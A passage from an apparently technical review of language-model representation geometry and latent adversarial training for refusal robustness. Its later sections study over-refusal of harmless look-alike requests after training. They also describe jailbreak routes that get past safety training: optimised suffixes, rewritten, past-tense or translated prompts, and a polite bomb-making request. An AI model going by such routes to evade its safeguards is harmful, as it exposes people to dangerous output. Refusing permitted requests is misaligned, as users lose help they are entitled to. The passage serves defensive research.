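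The transformation behind the causal inner product adds to this effect. It is a form of whitening, which rescales vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. Golechha and colleagues applied it to emotions and found joy and sadness nearly at right angles, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. They found the same geometry for categories of random objects, and even when they replaced U with random numbers. Their experiments repeated a follow-up study by Park's group on hierarchies such as mammals and animals, but the point about random directions also applies to the original study. The right angles are therefore weak evidence that the measure captures the structure of meaning.

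The method also defines concepts by pairs of single tokens, but a concept like truthfulness has no such pair, as Nguyen and Leng (2025) note in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. Even the pair "king" and "queen" could represent a change of gender, first letter or playing-card rank. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) add that the theory covers only the last layer, so it can't justify claims about the middle layers, where most steering takes place. Even at the last layer, it measures only differences in the next token, so it could place the prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Olympics very close together.

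A later proposal, explained in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), derives distance from the divergence between output distributions. It too has been worked out mainly for the last layer, and *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) leaves the geometry of intermediate layers to future research.

### When a few coordinates dominate

Cosine similarity can mislead when some coordinates are much larger than the rest. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the first coordinate it is 0. If the first coordinate is the same for every text, it doesn't help tell texts apart, but it still makes them all look alike.

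Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few large coordinates dominated cosine similarity in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, two randomly chosen tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and one coordinate out of 768 accounted for 99.6% of it. The large coordinates also affected which tokens looked similar. When one coordinate was removed from XLNet's last layer, the recomputed cosine similarities explained only 3% of the variation in the original ones. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

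They then set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were strongly related to a token's position and to punctuation, and they did not dominate the predictions. So cosine mostly reflected things that had little to do with meaning or the model's behaviour.

Newer models have an extreme version of this, known as massive activations, in which a few coordinates become enormous at certain tokens, often the first one in the text. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced these to one MLP, which produces them when a single coordinate of its input passes a certain value. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the affected token's state then points in nearly the same direction regardless of the text, and keeps that direction through the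 later layers.

A single token can ruin a comparison that averages over tokens. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging the states of all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random pairs. One early token caused this, and the results were usable only after the first position was left out.

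Leaving out the first token doesn't always help. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the states in the middle layers of ten models. Excluding the first position reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%. If one direction accounts for 97% of the variance, it also accounts for 97% of the average squared distance between two randomly chosen states, which leaves only 3% for all other differences between the texts.

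Delisle and Tan show that total variance can be a misleading measure for sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's states using a limited set of learned directions. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Most of the information about the text is likely to be outside that direction.

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) made a steering vector for each of four languages from pairs of sentences with and without a negation. Adding the vector while the model translated usually made it insert a "not", and subtracting the vector usually removed one. Generative models therefore represent negation as a fairly consistent shift in their states, though the study doesn't show whether this shift is larger than the distance between paraphrases.

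In Gemma-3-4B, the vectors for different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, which fell to 0.64 when Nguyen and colleagues set one coordinate to zero. That coordinate accounted for 86% to 93% of the vectors' squared length, yet removing it changed the success rate of the steering by only 0.4 percentage points on average. A large coordinate can also lower the similarity. In Gemma-3-1B, removing the largest coordinate raised the similarity from 0.54 to 0.64, because that coordinate was large for some languages and small for others. In the Qwen and Llama models they tested, removing the largest coordinate made almost no difference.

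### What whitening repairs

Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy was to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarity then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and the later layers no longer seemed to lose information about meaning. If a coordinate is large but nearly constant, subtracting the average is enough, as in the word-association study. If a large coordinate varies a lot, it distorts Euclidean distance as well as cosine similarity, and one also has to rescale it.

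Unlike standardising, whitening the states also removes correlations between coordinates. It fixes two of the problems above. No direction can dominate, because all directions have the same variance. Whitened distances also don't depend on A, because A changes the covariance along with the states, so whitening cancels the stretching.

But whitening uses no information about meaning. It gives equal weight to a direction that separates requests for help from requests for harm and a direction that contains only noise, even though a model's outputs are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Whitening the states can also disagree with the causal measure, because it gives full weight to directions that have no effect on the logits, which the causal measure ignores. Neither measure depends on the choice of A, so that property can't decide between them. Delisle and Tan cite results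 in which whitening made it easier to find recognisable concepts with sparse autoencoders but made the reconstructions less accurate. Cao's weights, by contrast, came from examples of paraphrases and negations. Making distance follow meaning more closely requires some examples of what does and doesn't preserve meaning.

### Similar outputs do not guarantee similar states

Two models that behave alike may also have to arrange their states alike. This is true at the last layer if their outputs are exactly equal and the vectors of one model span the whole space. Their final states can then differ only by an invertible linear map, so the matrix A accounts for every possible difference between them.

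Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this breaks down when the outputs are only nearly equal. They measured the difference between outputs by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity that ordinary training in effect reduces. Their construction goes as follows:

1. Give every token an unembedding vector of the same length ρ, and place each state closest in angle to the vector of its most likely next token.
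2. Make a second model by shuffling the vectors among the tokens, and move each group of states along with its token.
3. Increase ρ. Both models become almost certain of the same next token, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero.

The third step doesn't move the states. Groups that are close together in one model can be far apart in the other, and for some shuffles, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. The models still assign different relative probabilities to the unlikely tokens, but those probabilities are too small to affect the KL divergence.

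The same study also defines a stricter distance between models, based on how their log-probabilities vary across inputs and tokens. If two models are within ε by this measure, the dissimilarity between their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions.

A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, obtained similar guarantees from a simpler measure, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits. A small KL divergence does limit this difference if every token has at least some minimum probability τ:

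(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

In practice this limit is very weak. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/128,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 70 million.

The researchers tested this by training "student" models to imitate a "teacher". On a small artificial task, all the students matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%. Students that learned by matching logits had states almost exactly equal to a linear map of the teacher's, with a score of 0.999 out of 1. Those that learned by reducing KL divergence scored 0.58, and in the plotted example, different classes had become neighbours. On pictures of birds, the KL students recognised the species as well as the teacher did, but a linear classifier could hardly read attributes such as crest colour from their states. These were small models for artificial data and images, so the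 results are weak evidence about large language models, though the theory covers their last layer too. They are still a reason not to transfer a threshold from a model to a smaller copy that imitates it. They also matter for evaluations of unlearning, which compare the states of two models.

### Why every use needs a threshold

Zero distance can't serve as the test of sameness under any of these measures, because different prompts almost surely have different states. Nikolaou and colleagues proved this by treating the squared distance between any two different prompts' last-token states as a function of the model's parameters. In a transformer with smooth components, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.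 Nikolaou and colleagues found parameters for which the distance isn't zero, so the function can't be zero everywhere. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of landing on the set where it is zero. Training doesn't lead there either, because a step of gradient descent can't flatten a region of parameter space with volume into a set without any.

The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and a finite number of training steps of limited size. It doesn't cover models whose weights have been rounded to save memory, and anyone can force a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. But the researchers' tests found no collisions, even with rounding. In the main test, they compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They then took the ten prompts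 with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared another 343 billion pairs per model.

A suitable distance threshold depends heavily on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two of the 100,000 prompts were 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore keep all the prompts separate at the middle layer but not at the first.

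A useful threshold has to be large enough to include harmless variations such as paraphrases and typos. A threshold below the smallest gap between any two texts would make the proxy sound, but only because it would never count two different texts as the same. Even a typo can shift the representation a long way. In three models, *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a single typo turned the state at the typo's position by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while the baseline between different prompts was 34.6 degrees. At that position, a threshold loose enough to accept the typo would also accept many unrelated prompts.

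Cosine similarity can hide how large such differences are. Turning a state by 30 degrees moves it about three times as far as turning it by 10, but the similarities are 0.866 and 0.985, so both pass a threshold of 0.85. RILKE's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees, which is less than the average effect of a typo in *Latent Undertow*. But RILKE compares states at the last token, and a typo earlier in the text may move that state much less.

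## How far can an internal state move before the output changes?

RILKE's threshold allows a turn of at most 26 degrees. Whether that is a large shift depends on how much it changes the model's output. Researchers can measure this directly by shifting an activation, running the remaining layers, and comparing the new next-token probabilities with the original ones. In these experiments, two shifts of the same length can have very different effects, and small shifts tend to change the output least when they start from an activation that real text produced.

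### The effect of a small shift

Let h be an activation, δ a small displacement added to it, and p and q the next-token distributions before and after. The KL divergence between them is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ pᵥ log(pᵥ / qᵥ),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so it has a minimum at δ = 0. Its slope there is zero, and for small displacements the quadratic term is the one that counts:

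KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = JᵀHJ.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive this formula for activations in the middle layers, and *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses the same expansion for input embeddings. The matrices are as follows:

- J, the Jacobian, records how fast each coordinate of the final state changes as each coordinate of h changes. Jδ is therefore roughly the shift that arrives at the last layer.
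- H is the Fisher information matrix at the last layer. It equals the covariance of the rows of the unembedding matrix U, with each token weighted by its current probability.
- F is the same information "pulled back" through J, so that it applies to displacements of h.

δᵀFδ is the probability-weighted variance of the changes in the logits. Suppose a model is evenly split between two tokens, and a displacement raises one of their logits by 0.2. The variance is 0.01 and the divergence is about 0.005. If the displacement instead raises both logits by 0.2, the probabilities stay the same and the divergence is zero. The causal distance of Park and colleagues also measures the spread of logit changes, but it counts every token in the vocabulary equally, however unlikely it is in context.

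For a two-dimensional example, let F = diag(100, 0.01) and take two displacements of length 0.1. The last column shows how far a 50/50 probability split between two tokens would have to shift to give the same divergence.

| Displacement | Divergence | Equivalent change to a 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 | about 90/10 |
| (0, 0.1) | ½ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 | about 50.5/49.5 |

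These displacements are equal in Euclidean distance, but a displacement in the second direction would have to be a hundred times as long to reach a divergence of 0.5.

Real models are more lopsided than this. Wang and colleagues computed F exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose states have 768 coordinates. The median ratio of the largest sensitivity to the smallest was 50 to 95 million, depending on the layer. The effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry most of the sensitivity, was about 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. If 18 directions shared all the sensitivity equally, a shift along one of them would cause about 43 times the divergence of a typical random shift of the same length. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the effective rank was only 3 to 6 out of 4,096, but the method kept only the 50 strongest directions, which capped the result at 50.

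The formula is accurate only near the starting state. Wang and colleagues derived a radius within which its error stays below a chosen fraction. In small artificial models where they could compute this radius, their steering shifts were typically 82 to 1,183 times as long as the radius. At those distances, the formula still gave nearly the right direction for steering, but its estimate of the size of the divergence was no longer guaranteed to be accurate.

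### From small shifts to real edits

Replacing even one word of a prompt can be too large a change for the local formula. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, took 200 messages that a bank's customers might send to a chatbot and made 50 variants of each by replacing a single token. They then compared several distances between the variants' input embeddings with the actual divergence between the model's outputs. The figures are rank correlations, averaged over the 200 messages:

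| Distance between two prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Weighted by F at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weighted by F, averaged over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by F all along the line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

When Cavanagh and colleagues replaced "you" with "Vous" in one message, "someone stole my card can you shut it down", Qwen3 replied entirely in French. This was the most disruptive of the 50 edits. It ranked 32nd by Euclidean distance, 26th when they used F at the original prompt only, and second when they followed F along the line. The customer still wants the card blocked, so the weighted distance closely tracks the model's output rather than the meaning of the request.

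Following F along the line requires several runs of the model, including one on the edited prompt, while a single ordinary run on that prompt gives the exact divergence. It is still useful because it shows how much the sensitivity changes along the way. Around halfway between two prompts, the sensitivity was about 1.6 times as high as at the ends in Qwen3, and about four times as high in GPT-2. The models were therefore less sensitive at real prompts than at the points between them, which are not the embeddings of any token.

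### Plateaus around real states

*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, July 2024) describes rotating early-layer activations of GPT-2 Small in random directions while keeping their length fixed. When the starting activation came from real text, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a flat stretch that Heimersheim and Mendel called an activation plateau. When the starting activation was artificial, drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately.

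Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tried to imitate real states more closely by building artificial ones from the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder. Their best version also copied how often those directions occur and the angles between them. Real states still had the flattest plateaus. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) also found that real states differ in geometry from statistically similar artificial ones. It describes real states as lying in separate basins that attract nearby states as they pass through the layers. Matching the statistics of real states is therefore not enough to reproduce their robustness.

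In September 2024, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at what lies between two real states. They took the states A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last token. They then ran the model on the first prompt, but replaced A with the mixture

A + α(B − A),

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. At each step, they measured how far the last layer's state had moved from its original position. For most unrelated prompts it hardly moved at first, then jumped, then levelled off again. They concluded that the space consists of stable regions, within which the output stays nearly constant, separated by narrow boundaries where a small step changes it a great deal.

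To test how general this was, the researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using two families of open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models. Models with random starting parameters showed almost no jump, and the change was close to linear. The jump sharpened during training, and this sharpening levelled off earlier in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion. Mixing at the seventh layer instead of the first gave smoother curves, but still a clear jump. Several other model families gave similar results, though Gemma did not.

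Janiak and colleagues also suggested that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but their evidence is weak. Part of it comes from six pairs of prompts they wrote themselves. The prompts in each pair differ only in their last word. The three pairs they called dissimilar, such as prompts ending in "was very" and "was in", produced a jump. The three they called similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. However, they classed "to call her" and "to call him" as dissimilar, and "pages of" and "pages in" as similar, which is hard to defend as a judgement about meaning. They also scaled every curve to end at 1, so a straight line means that the change was gradual, not that it was small. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger models of the same family.

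The remaining evidence comes from sorting many pairs of book passages by the steepness of the jump. The pairs with the gentlest curves consistently had the same last token. In one pair, the passages ended in "struck up 'Jockey to the" and "barely paid the", and had nothing else in common. This would be expected if the regions mostly reflect the last token. After a single layer, the state at that position has taken in information from the rest of the text only once. Such a region can group texts that lead to similar next words, but that is little reason to think the texts mean the same thing.

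### Which directions the model resists

One explanation for plateaus is error correction. Many researchers think that language models represent more features, such as gender or sentiment, than their states have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature slightly activates others. To compute reliably, a model would have to suppress this noise but still respond when a feature is really present.

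Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a prediction of this theory. They rotated a state a by an angle θ towards a direction d,

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d,

where d has length 1 and is at right angles to a. This changes the direction of the state but not its length. They made the change at layer 2 and measured its effect at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which this effect passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum effect of the weaker one.

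They then rotated states towards mixtures of the two directions. If the model suppresses noise but not features, a mixture should have to go further to break the plateau than either direction alone. Let x and y be the parts of the shift along the two directions, each divided by the amount that breaks the plateau on its own. The breaking points fitted a curve of the form

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

With p = 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction. This is what a quadratic formula like ½δᵀFδ would give if the two directions didn't interact. With p above 2, the curve bulges outwards and mixtures have to go further. The median exponents for Gemma-2-9B were:

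| Type of direction | How the researchers obtained it | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The most active of its learned directions | 2.19 |
| MELBO | A search for directions with a large effect on later layers | 2.16 |
| Random difference | Average difference between unrelated texts | 2.02 |
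| Random | Drawn evenly from all directions | 2.02 |
| Principal component | The directions in which real states vary most | 1.97 |

The internal state can move further along a mixture of likely features than along a single one before the output changes. The control directions showed no such difference. The result for contrastive directions held in five other models. When the researchers gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.

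The effect is consistent but small. If two directions are equally sensitive, an equal mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either alone, which is about 5% further for p = 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent may be higher, because their directions only approximate the model's real features. In a toy network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4, and fell to 2.3–2.6 when they used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. But even at p = 3.4, an equal mixture has to go only 15% further. They also acknowledge that plateaus might come from a general robustness learned in training, or from a mechanism that moves unusual states back towards normal ones, without any correction of individual features.

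### Equal lengths, unequal effects

Tests with random noise can overstate a model's robustness. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced states in GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder's close but inexact reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological because the autoencoder's training objective had penalised errors only by their length.

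In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reproduced the gap between reconstruction errors and random errors, but questioned the comparison because real states vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gurnee's random errors were spread evenly over all directions. They shifted each state along the difference between two other real states, or between two random states with a realistic covariance. These shifts generally disrupted the output about as much as the reconstructions did, though the match varied between layers and was almost exact at layer 6. On this evidence, the gap arose because evenly spread random errors were unusually harmless, rather than because reconstruction errors were unusually harmful.

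The same study also weakened an earlier result from Heimersheim and Mendel, who had reported that a shift towards another real state leaves the plateau sooner than a shift towards a random one. Both kinds of shift also subtract the original state, and that subtraction has a large effect of its own. Without it, the difference almost disappeared, and Heimersheim added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the result. The "random difference" directions in the 2026 study avoid this problem because they come from other texts and have the covariance of real states.

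The distance proxy has much the same problem whether or not the reconstructions are pathological, because errors of equal length had clearly unequal effects on the output. Errors that arise in practice also don't point in random directions. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear formula can predict about half of an autoencoder's error vector from the original state. A developer who finds a model stable out to some distance under noise spread evenly in all directions has therefore learned little about other shifts of that length.

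### When closeness is locally sound

Closeness is good evidence that the output has barely changed if the starting state comes from real text, the shift stays inside the plateau, and the distance measure weights each direction by how sensitive the model is to it. These conditions need checking for each model and layer. The 40-degree figure for GPT-2 came from random directions, and an optimiser can find a shorter way off the plateau. Measuring F at the starting state isn't enough either, because sensitivity can rise sharply further along.

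An unweighted ball that meets these conditions excludes many harmless shifts. In the example with F = diag(100, 0.01), suppose a developer accepts a divergence of up to 0.005. The state can then move by 0.01 in the sensitive direction and by 1 in the other. A ball that is safe in every direction must have a radius of 0.01, so it excludes nearly all the harmless shifts. A ball of radius 1 includes them, but it also includes shifts that change the output far more than the developer accepts. The weighted measure replaces the ball with an ellipse 100 times as long as it is wide, which fits both limits.

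Even then, only the distribution of the next token stays the same. Texts with different meanings can share a next token, as the prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Olympics do. A shift can also leave the next token unchanged but alter the words after it, because later positions use attention to read information from the middle layers at the shifted position. The input embeddings of a nine-token message in Qwen3-0.6B have 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 coordinates, but their influence on the next token passes through a final state with only 1,024. The formula therefore gives a divergence of zero in at least 8,192 independent directions, even if the rest of the reply changes. Cavanagh and colleagues measured only the first token of each reply, so their high correlations don't settle what happens to later tokens.

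Comparing whole continuations, as Liu, Trager and colleagues do, would catch many of these cases. It would not help when the model is insensitive to a change of meaning, as the digit classifier of Tramèr and colleagues was. For example, a language model that ignores the "never" in "never take this with alcohol" may give the same reply with or without that word, and the reply would be wrong for one of the two sentences.

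## What does latent adversarial training assume about the states around a prompt?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) teaches a language model to give one response throughout a region of internal states around each training prompt. The resulting insensitivity is deliberate, unlike that of a model that ignores the "never" in "never take this with alcohol". Whether LAT makes the model safer depends on two assumptions: the chosen response must be right everywhere in the region (soundness), and training there must protect against the prompts people will actually write (completeness).

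### One training step

Casper and colleagues had the optimiser search for any shift that made the right response less likely. Later versions for chatbots aim at a particular bad response instead. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, start from a harmful prompt x, a harmful response ŷ and a refusal y. The optimiser looks for the shift δ*, of length at most ε, that minimises

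Loss(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ),

and training then adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

Loss(g(f(x) + δ*), y).

As before, f is the part of the model below the shifted layer and g is the part above it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that shifting several layers worked better than shifting one, and chose four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ε. They shifted only the states at the prompt's token positions.

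Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, proposed, applies the shift to the input token embeddings E(x). Its objective is

min over θ of Σ [ log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ*) − log p(y | E(x) + δ*) ] − Σ log p(r | u).

The first sum runs over harmful prompts, and the second over ordinary prompts u with good answers r. Each token's embedding gets its own shift of length at most ε. One training step goes as follows:

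1. Take a harmful prompt, a harmful response to it, and a safe response. In these experiments the safe response was always "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Calculate how the probability of the harmful response depends on each coordinate of the embeddings, and move every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises it. Pull back any shift that has become longer than ε.
3. Repeat this until the optimiser has taken ten steps.
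4. Keep the shift fixed and change the model's parameters so that, at the shifted embeddings, the safe response becomes more likely and the harmful one less likely.
5. In the same update, make the good answers to ordinary prompts more likely. Without this part, the model may learn to refuse everything.

Suppose the harmful response has a probability of 0.01 at the prompt and 0.6 at the shifted embeddings. Ordinary refusal training would have little left to correct, but CAT trains the model at the shifted embeddings, where there is much more to correct.

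The method's main attraction is its speed. An earlier method that trained on adversarial texts needed 2,565 forward passes through the model to find each one, while CAT needs ten forward and ten backward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma, a small model from Google, with a variant of CAT without the shifts. Gemma became no more robust, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gains.

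### How researchers set the radius

None of these studies derived ε from a measurement of meaning. Casper and colleagues trained with several values and plotted the trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness. To compare layers fairly, they set ε to a fixed proportion of the activations' length. They acknowledge that the size of the shift is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of values and chose among them. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of a token embedding, depending on the model. In their tests on Gemma, larger balls made the model more robust but less useful, and eventually useless.

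Casper and colleagues clipped the shifted activations to the minimum and maximum "across all neurons" in the batch. This excludes extreme values, but it doesn't confine the search to states that text can produce. If two coordinates always rise and fall together in real text, clipping still allows one to be at its maximum while the other is at its minimum. And if all coordinates share the same limits, a single massive activation in the batch widens the range for all of them.

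The same study tested whether the measure of distance matters. Pixels all have a similar range of values, so one radius can suit them all, but some neurons vary far more than others. Casper and colleagues therefore tried a normalised distance, which multiplies the shift in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation in the batch, so that coordinates that vary more can move further. They found no clear difference on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7B-chat. This suggests that the benefits of LAT don't depend on getting the measure exactly right, but it doesn't show that either measure tracks differences in meaning.

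### What the ball contains

The ball that Xhonneux and colleagues used around a prompt's embeddings probably contains no other text. Its radius is 0.05 to 0.1 times an embedding's length, so a shift within it turns an embedding by at most 3 to 6 degrees. In *TOKDRIFT*, edits as small as an extra space left the input embeddings almost at right angles to the originals. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are 1.41 lengths apart, which is 14 to 28 times the radius. The *TOKDRIFT* measurement comes from a different model, and a vocabulary may include a few tokens with nearly identical embeddings, but replacing a typical token moves the prompt far outside the ball.

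The first premise then holds almost trivially, since the only text in the ball is the harmful prompt itself, which the model should refuse. The second premise, taken literally, fails because the ball contains no rewording of the prompt. The training can protect against rewordings only if it generalises, so that what the model learns close to one prompt also changes its behaviour far away.

Generalisation of this kind does occur. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with CAT or a variant of it, and all became more resistant on average to text attacks. Most of these attacks were either nonsense suffixes that an optimiser finds token by token or prompts that a second language model rewrites until one works. However, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B remained vulnerable to rewritten prompts after CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding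 attacks and its loss under suffix attacks, and suggest measuring the embedding loss as a proxy because it takes less compute. But the p-value of 0.0075 fits a correlation over only four models, and all of them were versions of Gemma.

In the deeper layers that LAT perturbs, the ball of radius ε around a prompt's state may well contain the states of other texts, because states there are no longer limited to a fixed set of token embeddings. Choosing ε by the results it gives doesn't show which texts these are.

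### When the right response changes inside the ball

Research on image recognition includes cases where the first premise is false. An ordinary adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model's answer changes but the right answer doesn't. In an invariance-based adversarial example, such as the digits altered by Tramèr and colleagues, the right answer changes and the model's stays the same. If a ball around an input crosses a real boundary between classes, a model that is robust throughout the ball gives the wrong answer in part of it.

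*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that safety training has a different aim from training an image classifier. The classifier has to preserve the label of each image, whereas a chatbot has to avoid harmful output whatever prompt it receives. Developers can therefore treat prompts as triggers for that output, and training doesn't have to preserve their meaning. If a shifted state would make the model produce harmful instructions, refusal is the correct response, even if the state corresponds to no text or to a text with another meaning.

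This reply works for states that no harmless prompt produces or resembles. But a model that refuses in too large a region will also wrongly refuse harmless requests. CAT's objective favours this error because it trains the model to refuse throughout a ball around each harmful prompt, but to be helpful only at the exact embeddings of ordinary prompts. If a harmless request resembles a harmful one, nothing in the objective trains the model to answer it unless the request is in the ordinary training data.

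Hu and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Llama-3-8B complied with 66.0% of them before adversarial training, 46.4% after CAT and 44.4% after LAT. The larger Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with CAT. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, hardly changed. CAT lowered Llama's from 0.638 to 0.637. Xhonneux and colleagues had already explained why such exams can miss the problem. Researchers usually run them without the chat format that marks a user's message, and a model may refuse far more often with that format.

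Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the same Llama model's compliance with harmless requests fell only from 100% to 99.8%. They had GPT-4 write these requests in the style of the harmful ones. Before latent adversarial training, the model answered all of them but refused a third of XSTest, so XSTest probably contains many more borderline cases, which a region of refusal would reach first.

The shifts may not have caused the whole fall. Hu and colleagues also trained a version of Llama to refuse a more varied set of harmful prompts without shifting any embeddings, and its compliance on XSTest fell to 53.6%, compared with 46.4% when they added the shifts. For that set of prompts, refusal training alone produced more than half of the fall. They don't report the same comparison for the prompts they used with CAT.

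Xhonneux and colleagues found a more basic failure. The harmful prompts in common training sets are nearly all commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and models trained on them tended to refuse commands and accept polite requests. One model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" and a polite request for bomb-making instructions. That model was trained on adversarial texts rather than on shifted embeddings, so the ball can't be the only cause. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own models, though these refused far fewer harmless commands. By the response test, such a model makes both errors, since it treats a harmless command like a harmful one and a polite harmful request like a harmless one.

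### Which prompts the training protects against

Hu and colleagues distinguish two reasons adversarial training can fail. The search may miss the worst shift around a training prompt, or the training prompts may not represent what people write. They argue that researchers have concentrated on the first, which would explain why simple tricks, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it, still work on trained models.

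Hu and colleagues' own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), changes the set of prompts. It uses a diffusion language model, which fills in missing text at any position instead of writing from left to right. Given a harmful response and a blank prompt, the model generates prompts that could plausibly have led to that response. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 most effective for each, and ran CAT on these.

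They compared DAT with CAT, LAT and MixAT, which trains on both adversarial texts and shifted embeddings. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests from a separate collection. The random variations change details such as spelling and capitals, and the attacker may try many of them. In the fifth column, a request counts as broken if any of five types of attack succeeded.

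| Training | Optimised suffixes | Random variations | Prompts from the diffusion model | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.660 |
| CAT | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.464 |
| LAT | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.444 |
| MixAT | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.456 |
| Diffusion prompts, no shifts | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.536 |
| DAT | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.464 |

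CAT and LAT protected the model almost completely from suffixes and random variations, but hardly at all from fluent prompts drawn from the diffusion model. Training on diffusion prompts without shifts stopped most diffusion prompts but few random variations. Only training on diffusion prompts with shifts worked against both. The shifts and the choice of prompts therefore seem to protect against different attacks.

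The comparison favours DAT in one respect, because DAT trained on diffusion prompts, the kind that produced the widest gap in the test. The harmful requests were different, but the 0.32 still doesn't show how DAT would do against natural prompts from another source. This doesn't affect the figures for CAT and LAT, since neither trained on diffusion prompts.

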